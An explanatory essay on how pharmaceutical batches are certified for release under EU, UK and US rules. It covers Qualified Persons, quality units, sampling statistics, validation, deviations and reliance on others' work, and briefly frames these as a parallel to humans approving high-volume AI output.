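# Personal Certification of Machine-Produced Output: What Pharmaceutical Batch Release Shows About Sign-Off at High Volume

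## How a batch of medicine is released and who signs for it

Batch release is the decision that a particular quantity of a medicine may leave the manufacturer's control and go on sale. Drug regulators license the medicine and the factory and inspect the factory from time to time, but they mostly leave the manufacturer to judge each batch, under rules about who may do so. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a Qualified Person (QP), a named individual with legally prescribed training, signs a statement for every batch. In the United States, the quality unit, a part of the company independent of production, does this job. Under either system, the people who approve a batch see almost none of the product in it, because a batch can contain a million tablets and most of the useful tests destroy the tablet.

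The arrangement is about fifty years old. It is worth studying closely partly because people who approve code and documents written by AI systems are now in a similar position, with more output than they can read.

### One batch of tablets, from powder to stock

Suppose a company makes 500 mg paracetamol tablets. Two permissions must be in place before it can sell any. The marketing authorisation is the regulator's approval of the medicine, including how the company must make and test it. The manufacturing authorisation is a licence to make medicines of that kind at a particular site. Different companies often hold the two. The company must also follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the binding rules on how manufacturers make and test medicines and keep records. US texts call this CGMP, where the C stands for "current".

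A batch is a defined quantity of a medicine that a company makes in one process run and intends to be uniform. The Council of the EU (2026), in its compromise text for a new EU medicines directive, defines it as all the units that come from the same initial quantity of material and have gone through the same series of operations. Where production is continuous, the batch is everything made in a given period. US regulations put more stress on the intention that the batch have uniform character and quality within specified limits.

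For our tablets, operators weigh out the paracetamol and the excipients (inactive ingredients such as starch), mix them, granulate the mixture, dry it, press it into tablets and seal the tablets in blister packs. At intervals during pressing, someone checks the weight and hardness of a handful of tablets. All of this goes into the batch record, the file that shows how the company made and tested the batch. It holds the weights, ingredient lot numbers, machine settings, times, and the signatures or initials of the people who carried out and checked each important step.

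Suppose the dryer runs ten minutes longer than the instructions allow. That is a deviation, a departure from the approved process or procedure. Somebody has to write it up, find out why it happened and judge whether it could have affected the tablets.

The laboratory then tests samples against the specification, the list of tests and limits that the regulator approved. For the amount of active substance, the Council's text keeps the usual European limit of 5% either way at the time of manufacture, unless the company can justify another one. Our tablets should therefore contain between 475 and 525 mg. A reading of 460 mg would be an out-of-specification result, meaning one outside the approved limits, and the company would have to investigate it. The investigation may find a laboratory mistake, such as a wrongly diluted sample, in which case the result is not evidence about the tablets. If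 it finds no such mistake, the company must treat the result as a real failure of the batch.

Record review comes next. Under the EU's GMP guide, according to the trade article *Batch Records*, the head of production must ensure that someone evaluates and signs the production records. All records must be available to the QP, who has no general obligation to read them personally.

What happens after that has a fixed order. In the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU's GMP guide that deals with certification, release consists of three steps:

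1. Staff check the manufacture and testing of the batch under defined release procedures.
2. A QP certifies that the finished batch complies with GMP and with its marketing authorisation. This is the quality release.
3. The company transfers the batch to saleable stock, or exports it, taking the certification into account.

Until the second step is complete and the QP has signed, the tablets are not for sale. They stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to another site that the authority has approved for the purpose. The company needs safeguards against premature transfer, either physical, such as a separate storage area and labels, or electronic, such as a validated computer system that stops staff from shipping uncertified stock.

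The batch may still be certified despite the over-long drying. The European Commission allows a QP to consider certifying a batch after an unexpected deviation if the registered specifications are still met. The company must also investigate thoroughly, correct the root cause and conclude, through a documented risk assessment, that the potential effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible. A confirmed out-of-specification result on the finished tablets would fail the first condition, leaving the QP no discretion to certify the batch.

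The certificate is short. It lists the product, strength, pack size, batch number and destination country. In one sentence, the QP then certifies that all the manufacturing stages ran "in full compliance with the GMP requirements of the EU" and with the marketing authorisation in the destination country. The QP's name, signature and date follow.

The QP also records the certification in a register, or an equivalent document kept for the purpose, and the entry must show that the batch meets the legal conditions for release. The company must keep the register up to date as operations go on and available to inspectors for at least five years. If patients later report a defect, or the company has to recall the batch, the authority can quickly find out which QP signed and which records support the signature.

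### The Qualified Person in EU and UK law

The role of Qualified Person (QP) dates from 1975, when the European Community adopted Directive 75/319/EEC. QPs now work under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), which covers the role in Articles 48 to 52.

Article 48 requires the holder of a manufacturing authorisation to have the services of at least one QP "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. A company cannot get the authorisation without one. It must also enable the QP to do the work, for example by providing the necessary facilities, and must tell the authority immediately if it has to replace a QP unexpectedly. An owner with the right qualifications may act as QP, which makes sense for a very small firm, though the person certifying the batches then has a commercial interest in their release.

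Article 49 normally requires a QP to have completed a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, veterinary medicine, chemistry, pharmaceutical chemistry and technology, or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, from organic chemistry to toxicology. The candidate also needs at least two years of practical experience at licensed manufacturers, in analysing medicines and in the other testing that quality depends on. This is reduced by one year if the course lasted five years, and by eighteen months if it lasted six. Article 50 protected people who were already doing the job when the 1975 directive came into application. PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* explains that the national authority also has a say over individuals, because a QP must be registered with it or have its approval, depending on the country.

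Article 51 requires the QP to ensure that each batch has been manufactured and checked in compliance with the law and the marketing authorisation, and to certify this in the register. Article 52 requires member states to enforce this duty through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and allows them to suspend a QP who faces proceedings for neglecting it.

The QP is responsible for one batch at a time, so a QP's certification is directly in question if a batch contains the wrong dose. The European Commission states explicitly that the marketing authorisation holder is responsible for how the medicine performs over its lifetime, including its safety and efficacy. If a properly made tablet is found after ten years to damage the liver in some patients, the holder is responsible and no QP signed anything false. The QP and the holder can also be in different companies, because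 the certifying QP has to belong to a manufacturer or importer described in the marketing authorisation, and the holder may have no factory.

A tablet may start as powder in one country, be pressed in a second and be packed in blisters in a third. Each manufacturing site within the EU must have its own QP. A QP at a site that does only part of the work signs a "confirmation", stating that those operations followed GMP and the written agreement between the sites. A QP must still certify the finished batch as a whole. That QP may take full responsibility for every stage or share it with the QPs who gave confirmations, on terms that all of them have formally agreed.

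Factories outside the EU generally have no QP to give a confirmation, so the directive also requires each imported batch to be tested in a member state. The tests must include a full qualitative analysis, a quantitative analysis of at least the active substances, and any other tests the marketing authorisation calls for. They are not required where the EU has a suitable agreement with the exporting country.

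The UK kept the Qualified Person (QP) role when it left the EU. The Royal Pharmaceutical Society, Royal Society of Biology and Royal Society of Chemistry maintain guidance for the role in their *QP Code of Practice* (2025). According to the code, UK law requires the QP to ensure that every batch meets national law, the marketing authorisation and GMP, and to certify each batch before sale or supply. The manufacturer's authorisation names the QPs, alongside the people responsible for production and quality control. A UK QP may rely on an EU QP's assessment under a contract between the two sides, which suggests the two regimes have diverged little.

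### The 2026 reform

The EU has just replaced the directive that governs batch release. Parliament gave its final approval to the new law, Directive (EU) 2026/2649, on 25 November 2026, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for paediatric research. The law's official title, reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026), includes the repeal of Directive 2001/83/EC. QPs will therefore probably keep certifying under the old articles for about two more years.

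The EU's pharmaceutical reform keeps the role of the Qualified Person (QP) but renumbers the provisions that govern it. They are Articles 151 to 154 in the Council of the EU's compromise text of February 2026, though the numbering could still change before the law is published. The wording of the central duty is almost unchanged. Each batch must comply with the law and the marketing authorisation, and the QP must certify this in a register that inspectors can consult for at least five years. The qualification requirements move to an annex. According to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a trade commentary, the change brings no real relief for candidates.

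The larger new provision covers decentralised manufacturing, in which a central factory oversees smaller sites that do some of the manufacturing or testing. This suits medicines that spoil too quickly to transport, such as some cell therapies prepared close to the patient. Under the Council's text, the smaller sites must be registered but need no manufacturing authorisation of their own, and the QP at the central site is responsible for supervising them. That QP must audit them regularly, including in person, confirm in writing that the company has verified their compliance with GMP, and report changes to the authority every year. The company must provide QP resources in proportion to the number of sites and their activity. The old articles do not link the number of people who certify to the amount of work.

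### The US quality unit

American law requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit, rather than a Qualified Person. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, part of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations, gives the unit the "responsibility and authority" to approve or reject ingredients, containers, packaging, labels, part-finished materials and finished drugs. The unit also has authority to review production records to make sure that no errors have occurred or that the company has fully investigated any that did. Its responsibilities also cover products that another company makes under contract, and the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.

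The companion rule on records, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, requires the quality control unit to review and approve all of a drug's production and control records, including those for packaging and labelling, before the company releases or distributes a batch. If a batch fails a specification or the records contain an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate thoroughly, even if the batch has already been distributed. The investigation must cover other batches and other products that the same problem may have affected.

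Our tablets would go through much the same stages in Ohio as in Ireland: a batch record, a laboratory, a review, a decision. The difference lies in who owns the decision. The FDA's regulations define the quality control unit as any person or organisational element that the firm designates for the job, so in a small company it could be one employee. That employee needs suitable education, training and experience, but no particular degree and no entry on a government register. The FDA does not license the person who signs the release, and the company can give the task to somebody else next week without telling the agency. Responsibility rests on the unit, and through it on the firm. (Individual executives can still face liability under US law, by a separate route that does not depend on who signed the batch.)

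The two systems are more alike than this contrast suggests. European companies also have quality departments, and QPs in large companies rely heavily on them. American companies also put names on release documents. But only the European signer has a legal status separate from their position in the company.

### Inspections, Form 483s and warning letters

Most of what outsiders know about failed sign-off in the drug industry comes from documents that result from FDA inspections.

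The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives FDA investigators the right to enter a drug factory at reasonable times and examine its premises, equipment and records. They inspect factories in the United States and foreign sites that supply the American market. If a factory refuses or obstructs an inspection, its drugs count as "adulterated" and are illegal to sell.

If the investigators see conditions that they think may violate the law, they list them on a Form 483 and give it to the company's management at the end of the visit. They might write, for example, that the quality unit released a batch without investigating a failed test. The form contains the investigators' observations, not the agency's final view, and does not order the company to do anything. Companies normally answer within 15 working days so that the FDA will consider the answer before deciding what to do next.

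For serious problems, that next step may be a warning letter, in which the FDA publicly tells a firm of significant violations and asks it to correct them. Senior officials issue the letter after reviewing the inspection findings and, usually, the firm's response. In a manufacturing case, the FDA typically concludes in the letter that the firm's drugs are adulterated because its methods, facilities or controls do not conform to CGMP. Under the Act, drugs made this way are adulterated even if nothing is wrong with the drugs themselves, so the agency does not need to find a defective tablet.

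The FDA treats a warning letter as informal and advisory, not as a penalty. A federal appeals court held in Holistic Candlers v. FDA (2012) that such letters are not final agency action, so a company cannot sue to have one overturned. To force a firm to comply, the FDA can ask a court to order a seizure or an injunction, or stop a foreign firm's products at the border, and the Justice Department can prosecute. The FDA may also withhold new drug approvals that depend on the site until the firm has fixed the problems, and for many companies that alone is reason enough to comply.

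The FDA's letters are good but one-sided evidence. They are based on first-hand inspection and internal review, and they often describe particular batches, tests and records in detail. But they give the FDA's account, with trade secrets blacked out, and no court has tested the findings. They also cover only firms where the agency found something badly wrong, so readers can learn from them how sign-off fails but not how often.

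Many of these letters concern batches whose records were signed and which the quality unit had released, but investigators later found little basis for the approval. The signer's position looks much the same in a well-run factory. The batch may hold a million tablets, of which the laboratory has used up perhaps a hundred in testing, and the signer relies on a file that other people wrote. What must be true for one signature to mean something when the signer sees almost none of the product?

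## What a signer can truthfully assert about a batch nobody has fully inspected

Whether a QP signs truthfully depends on what they certify, and they certify less about the tablets than one might expect. Before anyone signs, staff can inspect tablets, by eye or with a camera, for chips, spots or a missing imprint. They can also test tablets by measuring a property such as the amount of paracetamol. A camera can check the surface of every tablet, but testing what is inside destroys the tablet, so the laboratory can test only some of them.

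To certify a batch, a QP signs a statement that every stage complied with GMP and the marketing authorisation. This is a claim about what happened in the factory, and the QP can make it without having looked at or measured a single tablet. The QP is not promising that each tablet contains 500 mg of paracetamol, or that the medicine will work. People can have good evidence about events they did not witness, so a QP can honestly certify a batch unseen, but only with evidence that every stage complied.

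### The list behind the certificate

In paragraph 1.6 of Annex 16, the European Commission names three things that the QP must personally ensure before certifying a batch:

- The manufacturing authorisation permits the certification.
- The batch meets any additional requirements of national law.
- The register, or an equivalent document, contains a record of the certification.

These three matters are administrative. Unless national law adds something more substantial, a QP could deal with them without knowing how much paracetamol is in the tablets.

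Paragraph 1.7 adds 21 points. The QP is responsible for ensuring them but may delegate the work to trained staff or outside parties. Nearly everything about the medicine itself is here. Grouped by subject, the points are:

| Subject | Points | What must be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The batch | 7 | Manufacture and testing followed GMP and the marketing authorisation. Records are complete, and staff made all the required in-process checks. Finished-product results meet the specification. Investigations have gone far enough to support certification, and no complaint or recall undermines it. Packs carry any required safety features. |
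| Process and staff | 3 | Processes remain validated and staff are trained. The company has assessed the effect of any changes. Stability data still support certification, and the company has dealt with its commitments to the regulator. |
| Materials | 6 | The QP has a documented supply chain. Sources and specifications match the marketing authorisation. Active substances, including imported ones, and excipients meet their own rules. Materials meet the limits on the risk of prion disease. |
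| Sites and arrangements | 5 | Every site complies with the marketing authorisation. Auditors have visited the relevant sites and the QP can see their reports. Technical agreements, self-inspection and distribution arrangements are in place. |

Only one of the 21 points concerns test results for the finished product. Many of the others hold for a large number of batches at once. A supplier audit or a training programme can support hundreds of certificates, so the QP does not need to investigate all 21 points afresh for each batch.

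On a strict reading, this leaves the QP little to do personally. A QP could check the licence, sign, and fill in the register while other people did everything else. This is plainer in the EU's newer rules for veterinary medicines. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025), the QP must verify at least 13 matters, from the source of the materials to the self-inspection programme, but may delegate all 13, and there is no separate list of personal checks. That leaves the QP to certify the batch, record the certification and formally notify the site that releases it. These rules have applied since 16 July 2026. Neary (2026), in *General Regulatory Update*, a presentation from the Irish medicines regulator, expects the requirements for human and veterinary medicines to stay aligned.

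The duty is probably more substantial than this. A QP who delegates the checking of a fact still certifies the fact. If the in-process checks never took place, the certificate is false, whoever was supposed to confirm them. Signing in good faith may reduce the QP's blame, but it doesn't make the statement true. The QP must also have detailed knowledge of the manufacturing steps that the certificate covers, and "on-going assurance" that relying on the company's quality system is justified. The certifying QP must know about any deviation that could affect compliance and take it into account. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice* adds that QPs who certify remotely must be able to demonstrate their knowledge of the product and process to the authority, which includes spending time at the site where applicable.

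According to *Revision of Annex 16*, a trade report on the public consultation, the European QP Association welcomed the clarification of which duties are personal, seeing it as a step towards harmonising practice between member states.

Still, the objection has some force. The three personal duties give a busy QP no guidance about which parts of the file deserve their personal attention, and a company could comply fully with paragraph 1.6 while employing a QP who never questions anything. The QP has few tasks to perform personally, but is accountable for those tasks and for a long list of conditions that must be true.

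### What a sample can show

US rules require a laboratory to determine that every batch of a drug meets its final specifications, including the identity and strength of each active ingredient. But the FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* states that testing alone cannot ensure quality, and gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million.

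The arithmetic is easiest for a defect that a unit either has or lacks, such as contamination in a sterile injection. Suppose 1% of the containers in a batch are contaminated and the laboratory tests 20. The chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the laboratory has only about an 18% chance of finding the problem. In general, if a fraction *p* of the units is bad, a sample of *n* units contains at least one bad unit with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

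| Share of units that are bad | Chance that 20 units include a bad one | Units needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 29,956 |

The FDA's *Guidance for Industry* on sterile drugs contains the same calculation. If 0.1% of a 10,000-unit lot is contaminated, the lot will pass a 20-unit sterility test 98% of the time. The FDA also cites the United States Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, whose sampling plan for sterility tests reliably detects contamination only when about 10% of the units are affected.

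The size of the batch hardly matters here, as long as the sample is a small part of it. A sample of 299 does about as well for a batch of 10 million as for one of 100,000. Testing a large batch more thoroughly is therefore sometimes practical. A sample of 2,995 is only 0.3% of our million paracetamol tablets, and the company could probably spare that many. But the laboratory work has to be repeated for each property that needs a separate test, and the result is still weak, because a defect rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 bad tablets. If only one tablet in the million were bad, the laboratory would have to test 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

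By the same formula, if all *n* units in a sample pass, one can say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For the FDA's 100 tablets, that limit is about 3%, so a batch of 2 million could still contain nearly 60,000 bad tablets.

Samples are more informative about properties that vary smoothly. If 30 tablets from a well-mixed batch all contain between 495 and 505 mg of paracetamol, it is very unlikely that many of the others contain 400 mg. But this inference depends on the powder having been well mixed, which the company has to know from other evidence.

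All these figures assume that the test never misses a bad unit and that the laboratory picks units independently and at random. The first assumption is false for sterility tests. The culture medium may support the growth of only some microorganisms (European Commission, *Annex 17*, 2018), so even 18% is optimistic. The second assumption sometimes fails too, and when it does, testing more units may not help.

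In 1971 a manufacturer put bottles of dextrose solution for intravenous drips through an autoclave, which kills microorganisms with pressurised steam. Because of a fault, only the bottles on the top two shelves were properly sterilised, according to the Science Museum's *Remembering the Devonport Incident 50 years on*. Five patients at Devonport Hospital in Plymouth, England, died in 1972 after receiving fluid from the batch. *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, by Meers, Calder and colleagues, attributed at least four deaths to acute endotoxic shock, a reaction to bacterial toxins.

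Suppose a third of the bottles in such a load stand on the lower shelf and are all contaminated. A random sample of 20 would miss the problem only about three times in 10,000. But if the sampler takes bottles only from the top shelves, every sample will be clean, whether of 20 bottles or 200. Clustered contamination is therefore a serious problem when the sampler takes whatever is easiest to reach, but not when the sample is truly random.

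FDA investigators still find this kind of sampling. *Shimoga Chemicals* (2026), a warning letter the agency issued in July, describes an Indian maker of clomiphene citrate, an active ingredient used in fertility treatment. Staff there routinely took samples from arbitrary locations, and the batch records did not specify where or how much to sample. The letter also records a manager's statement that in-process testing took place only when the owner supplied samples.

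Good practice sometimes means choosing samples deliberately rather than at random. For drugs filled under sterile conditions, the FDA recommends taking samples at the beginning, middle and end of the run and around any interventions, such as an operator reaching in to clear a jam, because these units are the most likely to be contaminated. The simple formula no longer applies when samples are chosen this way, and the company needs to know its process well enough to judge where contamination would occur.

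### How evidence about the process fills the gap

A company can say more about the tablets it did not test if it has reason to believe they are like the ones it did. Process validation is meant to supply that reason through documented evidence that a process consistently yields product meeting its specification.

The FDA describes the usual sequence in the Shimoga letter. The company first designs each significant stage to assure the quality of its inputs and outputs. It then runs qualification studies, in which it monitors and tests much more intensively than in normal production, to learn how much the product varies within a batch and whether the process is under control. These studies must succeed before the company sells anything. It must then keep monitoring the process for as long as it makes the product.

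For our tablets, this might mean taking powder from many places in the mixer, including the corners where mixing is worst, and tablets from every part of the pressing run. If the paracetamol content is the same throughout, batch after batch, the company has evidence that a small routine sample represents the rest. It would also want to test the process at the limits of the permitted settings. Drying times vary in routine production, so a process that works only when the dryer runs for exactly 40 minutes is a poor basis for certifying tablets.

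Past batches add to the evidence. Suppose that the company has made 200 batches in the same way and tested 20 units from each, with no failures. That is 4,000 clean units, and by the 3/*n* rule the average defect rate is probably below 0.075%. A 20-unit sample alone could only establish that it was below about 14%. (The rule of thumb gives 15%, but it is slightly off for small samples.)

The 0.075% is an average over all the batches, so it is a poor guide to batch 201 if the autoclave failed that morning or the supplier changed the starch. The company therefore also needs evidence that batch 201 was made like the earlier ones. Some of it comes from in-process controls, the checks staff make during production so that they can adjust the process if necessary. These can cover much more of the batch than the final tests do; a sensor on the press, for example, can register the force applied to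 every tablet.

Other evidence comes from following the process and the product over time. According to EMA, companies in the EU normally review each product every year, looking at deviations, complaints, returns, recalls and stability results. They must also check whether the medicine stays within specification until its expiry date. The veterinary regulation normally requires the company to add at least one batch of each strength and packaging type to its stability programme every year. When the company changes a machine or a material, it must assess whether its old evidence still applies and sometimes has to validate the process again.

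The argument therefore depends on the process staying the same or changing only in ways the company can detect and evaluate. A tablet press can meet this condition fairly easily, but that doesn't show whether an AI model can.

Validation reports can also fail to match what a factory does. At Shimoga, they left out one operation and did not cover how long staff routinely stored part-finished material. A QP or quality unit that relied on those reports would have had evidence about a different process from the one that made the batch.

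The EU is revising Annex 15, its guide to validation. A first draft is due this month and the final version in April 2028, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA* (2026), a trade news item. Neary's May list of texts under revision does not include Annexes 16 and 17.

### Releasing a batch without the final test

If evidence about the process can be better than a test on a sample, manufacturers should sometimes be able to drop the test. The European Commission allows this in two related forms, both requiring the regulator's approval for the specific product.

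Parametric release is the older and narrower one. The company releases a sterile product based on sterilisation data, such as temperature, pressure and time, without testing the finished units for sterility. Companies can use it only for products sterilised in their final container by moist heat, dry heat or ionising radiation.

A temperature record can be better evidence of sterility than 20 test results, because sterilisation can reduce contamination to a rate too low for any feasible sample to confirm. Suppose each bottle of dextrose contains at most 100 microorganisms before it enters the autoclave, and every minute at 121°C kills 90% of those still alive. After eight minutes, the expected number of survivors per bottle is at most 100 × 0.1^8, or one in a million. Engineers call this a sterility assurance level of 10^-6. The standard definition, quoted in *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors*,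 is the probability that a single viable microorganism remains on an item after sterilisation.

But the calculation is reliable only if its inputs are correct. If the bottles contain heat-resistant spores that need two minutes for each 90% reduction, eight minutes leaves an average of 100 × 0.1^4 = 0.01 survivors per bottle, so about 1% of the bottles are contaminated. The 20-unit sterility test would miss this four times out of five. So before each sterilisation the company must measure how many microorganisms the filled units contain, taking samples from worst-case locations, and identify any it finds to confirm that they do not form spores.

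The company must first have a history of acceptable GMP compliance and a documented programme covering areas such as sterilisation-cycle validation, container integrity, maintenance and calibration. It must show for every cycle that the steriliser reached the validated conditions. Two people, or a validated computer system and a person, then check the record independently.

Devonport shows why the validation matters. A temperature probe near the top shelves would have recorded a satisfactory cycle. The company has to establish where the coldest point in the load is and how the instrument readings relate to it. Otherwise the readings will be no more representative of the load than the sample they replaced.

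Real-time release testing applies the same idea to other properties and to almost any kind of product. For example, our tablets might weigh 600 mg and be five-sixths paracetamol. If an optical sensor confirms the composition of the powder and a balance confirms the weight of a tablet, the company can calculate that the tablet contains 500 mg of paracetamol without dissolving it. This works only if the powder stays mixed on its way to the press. If the paracetamol settles to the bottom of the hopper, the calculated dose will be wrong even if both instruments are accurate.

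EMA's *Guideline on Real Time Release Testing* (2025) allows companies to omit some or all of the specific tests on the finished product if measurements taken during production accurately predict its properties. Before approval, the company must provide scientific evidence that the particular combination of measurements it uses makes accurate predictions. It also needs a plan for sensor failures and a regular review of whether the method still works. Both the assessors who evaluate the application and the inspectors who visit factories take part in the approval, since the argument depends on the science and on how the site operates.

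After a company gets approval for real-time release testing, the tests it no longer performs still appear on its certificate of analysis. The result reads "Complies if tested", with a footnote explaining that approved real-time release testing controls the property. This wording is unusually candid for a certificate, because the company states what it believes a test would show and discloses that nobody ran one.

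The company has to abide by the process data once it has chosen them as the better evidence. If the sterilisation data do not comply, it cannot release the batch on the strength of a passing sterility test. If real-time results fail or are heading towards failure, it may not switch to end-product testing for that batch. A batch with 1% of its units contaminated passes a 20-unit test 82% of the time, so a pass would hardly weaken the evidence that something went wrong. A company that could rely on whichever method gave a pass would also release more bad batches than it would using either method alone.

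### A batch that passes every test but comes from an unvalidated process

Suppose our tablets meet every limit in the specification, but the company never validated the process. The QP can truthfully say that the tested tablets complied, but cannot truthfully certify the batch, because one of the 21 points is that all manufacturing processes remain in the validated state.

The answer is similar in the US, where the tablets would count as adulterated and a quality unit that approved them would have approved something the company may not sell. Yet the FDA accepts that the risk to patients may be minimal. It usually advises people already taking a medicine from a non-compliant company not to stop, because interrupting treatment could be more dangerous.

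Refusing the batch could be called mere formalism, and for a simple tablet that objection is reasonable. Drug content, weight and hardness are easy to measure, and a company could learn a good deal by testing several thousand tablets from a one-off batch. Destroying the rest might cause a shortage for no benefit. The objection is much weaker for a sterile injection, since no affordable number of tests could rule out the contamination rates that matter. In both cases, extra testing covers only the defects somebody thought to test for, so it would miss an unexpected impurity from a dirty machine unless the method happened to detect it.

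Letting good test results substitute for validation would also have practical drawbacks, because companies would have less reason to validate and the results would become less informative.

Shimoga is a real but imperfect example. Besides inadequate validation, the FDA found that the firm had released a batch despite an unreported failing result, so the problem went beyond missing paperwork. The agency asked for a risk assessment covering all the ingredient already distributed without validation studies. The firm had recalled the product in May 2026, citing deficiencies in its quality system and concerns about its data.

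Companies sometimes recall medicines because of evidence about the process alone. *Microbial Landscape of Pharmaceutical Failures*, a review of FDA enforcement reports, lists 41 recalls of sterile drugs for non-sterility and another 33 because firms had not properly investigated out-of-limit readings from monitoring their staff and production areas. Those readings removed much of the reason for believing that the vials were clean, though they did not show that any particular vial was contaminated.

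### A batch within specification after an unexpected deviation

The case is harder when a company has a validated process but does not quite follow it. At the start of the process, our dryer ran ten minutes too long, but the tablets passed every test. Section 3 of Annex 16 may still allow the QP to certify the batch.

*Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016), by inspectors at the UK regulator, the MHRA, sets out the conditions. The company must correct the root cause, so it has to find it first. If it traces the extra ten minutes to a faulty timer and replaces the timer, the QP may be able to certify. If nobody can explain what happened, the QP cannot use this route, even if the tablets look good. An unexplained deviation may have had other effects that nobody tested for, and it may happen again.

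The deviation must also be unexpected. If the company discovers that the faulty timer affected three batches, the QP may consider all three for certification. But once the company knows about the fault, it cannot keep making tablets with the same timer and certifying each batch as having an unexpected deviation. Planned deviations don't qualify either. If the company wants to dry its tablets for longer in future, it must have the marketing authorisation changed.

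In an example from the MHRA, certification depends on the company's controls as well as the medicine's stability. A medicine labelled "store below 25°C" reaches 29°C for three days on its way to the EU. Existing data show that it remains stable for up to three months at 30°C. The QP may consider certifying it if the company had designed the shipment to stay within the limit. If the company had no temperature controls, the same stability data are not an acceptable justification.

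The medicine in the two shipments could be identical, and so could the evidence about it, but the companies differ in their ability to say what will happen next time. A company that controls its shipments can treat 29°C as an isolated event and correct the cause, while a company without that control has been lucky and might find the next container at 45°C. The rule also prevents companies from using a product's margin of safety as a substitute for controlling the process.

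Regulators do not entirely agree on how much discretion the QP has. For the MHRA, a batch that fails any registered specification, including one for part-finished material, falls outside section 3. The EMA is more flexible. It says a QP may be able to accept a departure from an in-process specification if a risk assessment confirms no impact on the process or the product, partly because the laboratory may be able to test the same property later. It also allows repeated deviations in exceptional circumstances, where the authorities have confirmed the need to avoid a supply disruption and the company is already correcting the cause.

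The provisions on unexpected deviations do not apply when a batch of a biological medicine fails a safety-critical in-process test for contaminants such as mycoplasma, a type of bacterium. In its *Questions and answers for biological medicinal products*, EMA expects companies to state in their applications that they will reject such a batch.

The veterinary regulation is looser about certifying a batch after an unplanned deviation. It requires an in-depth assessment showing no negative effect, but does not explicitly require finding the root cause. I doubt this difference means much, since other provisions require companies to investigate quality problems.

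The QP who certifies the over-dried tablets signs the standard statement that all stages ran "in full compliance", even though the batch departed from its registered process. The statement makes sense only if handling a deviation as Annex 16 allows counts as compliance, which seems to be the intended reading. The model certificate has no space to mention the deviation, and the company need not notify the authority if the conditions are met. But the MHRA expects the company to keep a record of every batch certified this way. Without that record, other QPs in the supply chain who rely on a colleague's confirmation would have no easy way of knowing what it covered.

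## When reliance on other people's work is well founded

A QP who certifies our tablets depends on the operators who weighed the powder, the analyst who measured the paracetamol and perhaps an auditor who visited the supplier two years ago. If any of them did their work badly, the certificate may be false.

The European Commission's *Certification by a Qualified Person and Batch Release* (2001), the earlier version of Annex 16, acknowledged in paragraph 3.2 that one QP usually cannot be closely involved with every stage of industrial manufacture. It therefore allowed the QP to rely in part on other people's advice and decisions. The QP first had to ensure that this reliance was "well founded", either from personal knowledge or from confirmation by other QPs within a quality system that the certifying QP had accepted.

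In the current Annex 16, the European Commission asks instead for the "on-going assurance" described earlier, which covers the company's whole quality system (procedures, training, deviations, audits and so on). The QP therefore has to keep checking that their reliance on a colleague is well founded, whereas the old wording would have let them satisfy themselves once and then rely on that colleague for years.

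The old text also gave little guidance on relying on people who are not QPs, such as an auditor or the manager of a factory in India. According to NSF-DBA, a consultancy, the regulators who planned the revision listed this among the points that member states interpreted differently. The 2015 version added a section on third-party audits, which partly addresses this.

### Reliance, delegation, trust and abdication

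Reliance is well founded when the signer has current evidence that justifies it. When the QP delegates the paracetamol measurement to the laboratory, that settles who does the job but not whether they do it well. Trusting the analyst's figure doesn't settle that either, because people can trust a careless analyst as easily as a good one. The QP's reliance is well founded if, for example, the analyst recently passed a proficiency check and a second laboratory gets similar results from the same samples.

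Abdication means signing whatever arrives, and it can look just like well-founded reliance, because in both cases the QP reads a figure and signs. One way to tell them apart is to ask the QP what finding would make them stop relying on the laboratory. A QP who cannot name such a finding has abdicated, and so has a QP who can name one but has no way of finding out if it occurred.

How long evidence stays current depends on how fast the thing it describes can change. A three-year-old audit may still be accurate about a factory's drains, but it is weak evidence about staff training if half the staff have since left. Annex 16 sets no expiry dates for evidence, so the company has to decide how long to rely on it.

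### Dividing a batch between QPs

Suppose an Irish site presses our tablets and a Belgian site packs them. The Irish QP signs a confirmation for the pressing, and the Belgian QP relies on it when certifying the finished batch.

The document in which the two QPs divide their responsibilities should also settle who assesses the effect of any deviation. Otherwise our over-long drying could easily go unassessed. The Irish QP might mention it in the batch record and leave the judgement to the Belgian QP, who hears nothing and assumes nothing happened. The European Commission's 2001 text was more explicit on this point. It required the supplying site to notify the recipient of deviations, out-of-specification results, investigations and complaints, and it required the certifying QP to ensure that someone verified the arrangements. For complicated supply chains, the *QP Code of Practice* suggests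 a direct agreement between the QPs in addition to the one between their companies.

A less obvious weakness of a confirmation is that the Irish QP confirms compliance with the marketing authorisation as the Belgian company described it. If the company sent an outdated version, the Irish QP can sign truthfully even though the tablets do not comply with the current one. The EMA does not let QPs treat communication failures between the authorisation holder and a manufacturer as unexpected deviations, so the Belgian QP could not certify the batch on that basis.

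EMA normally wants a direct written contract between the certifying manufacturer and every site that handles the batch. In exceptional cases it accepts a "chain of contracts", which links the two through other companies. The certifying manufacturer must then have access to every contract, assess in writing whether the arrangement works, approve changes in advance and ensure that every party is subject to audit. EMA holds the QP who certifies the finished batch responsible for it overall, however the QPs divide the work.

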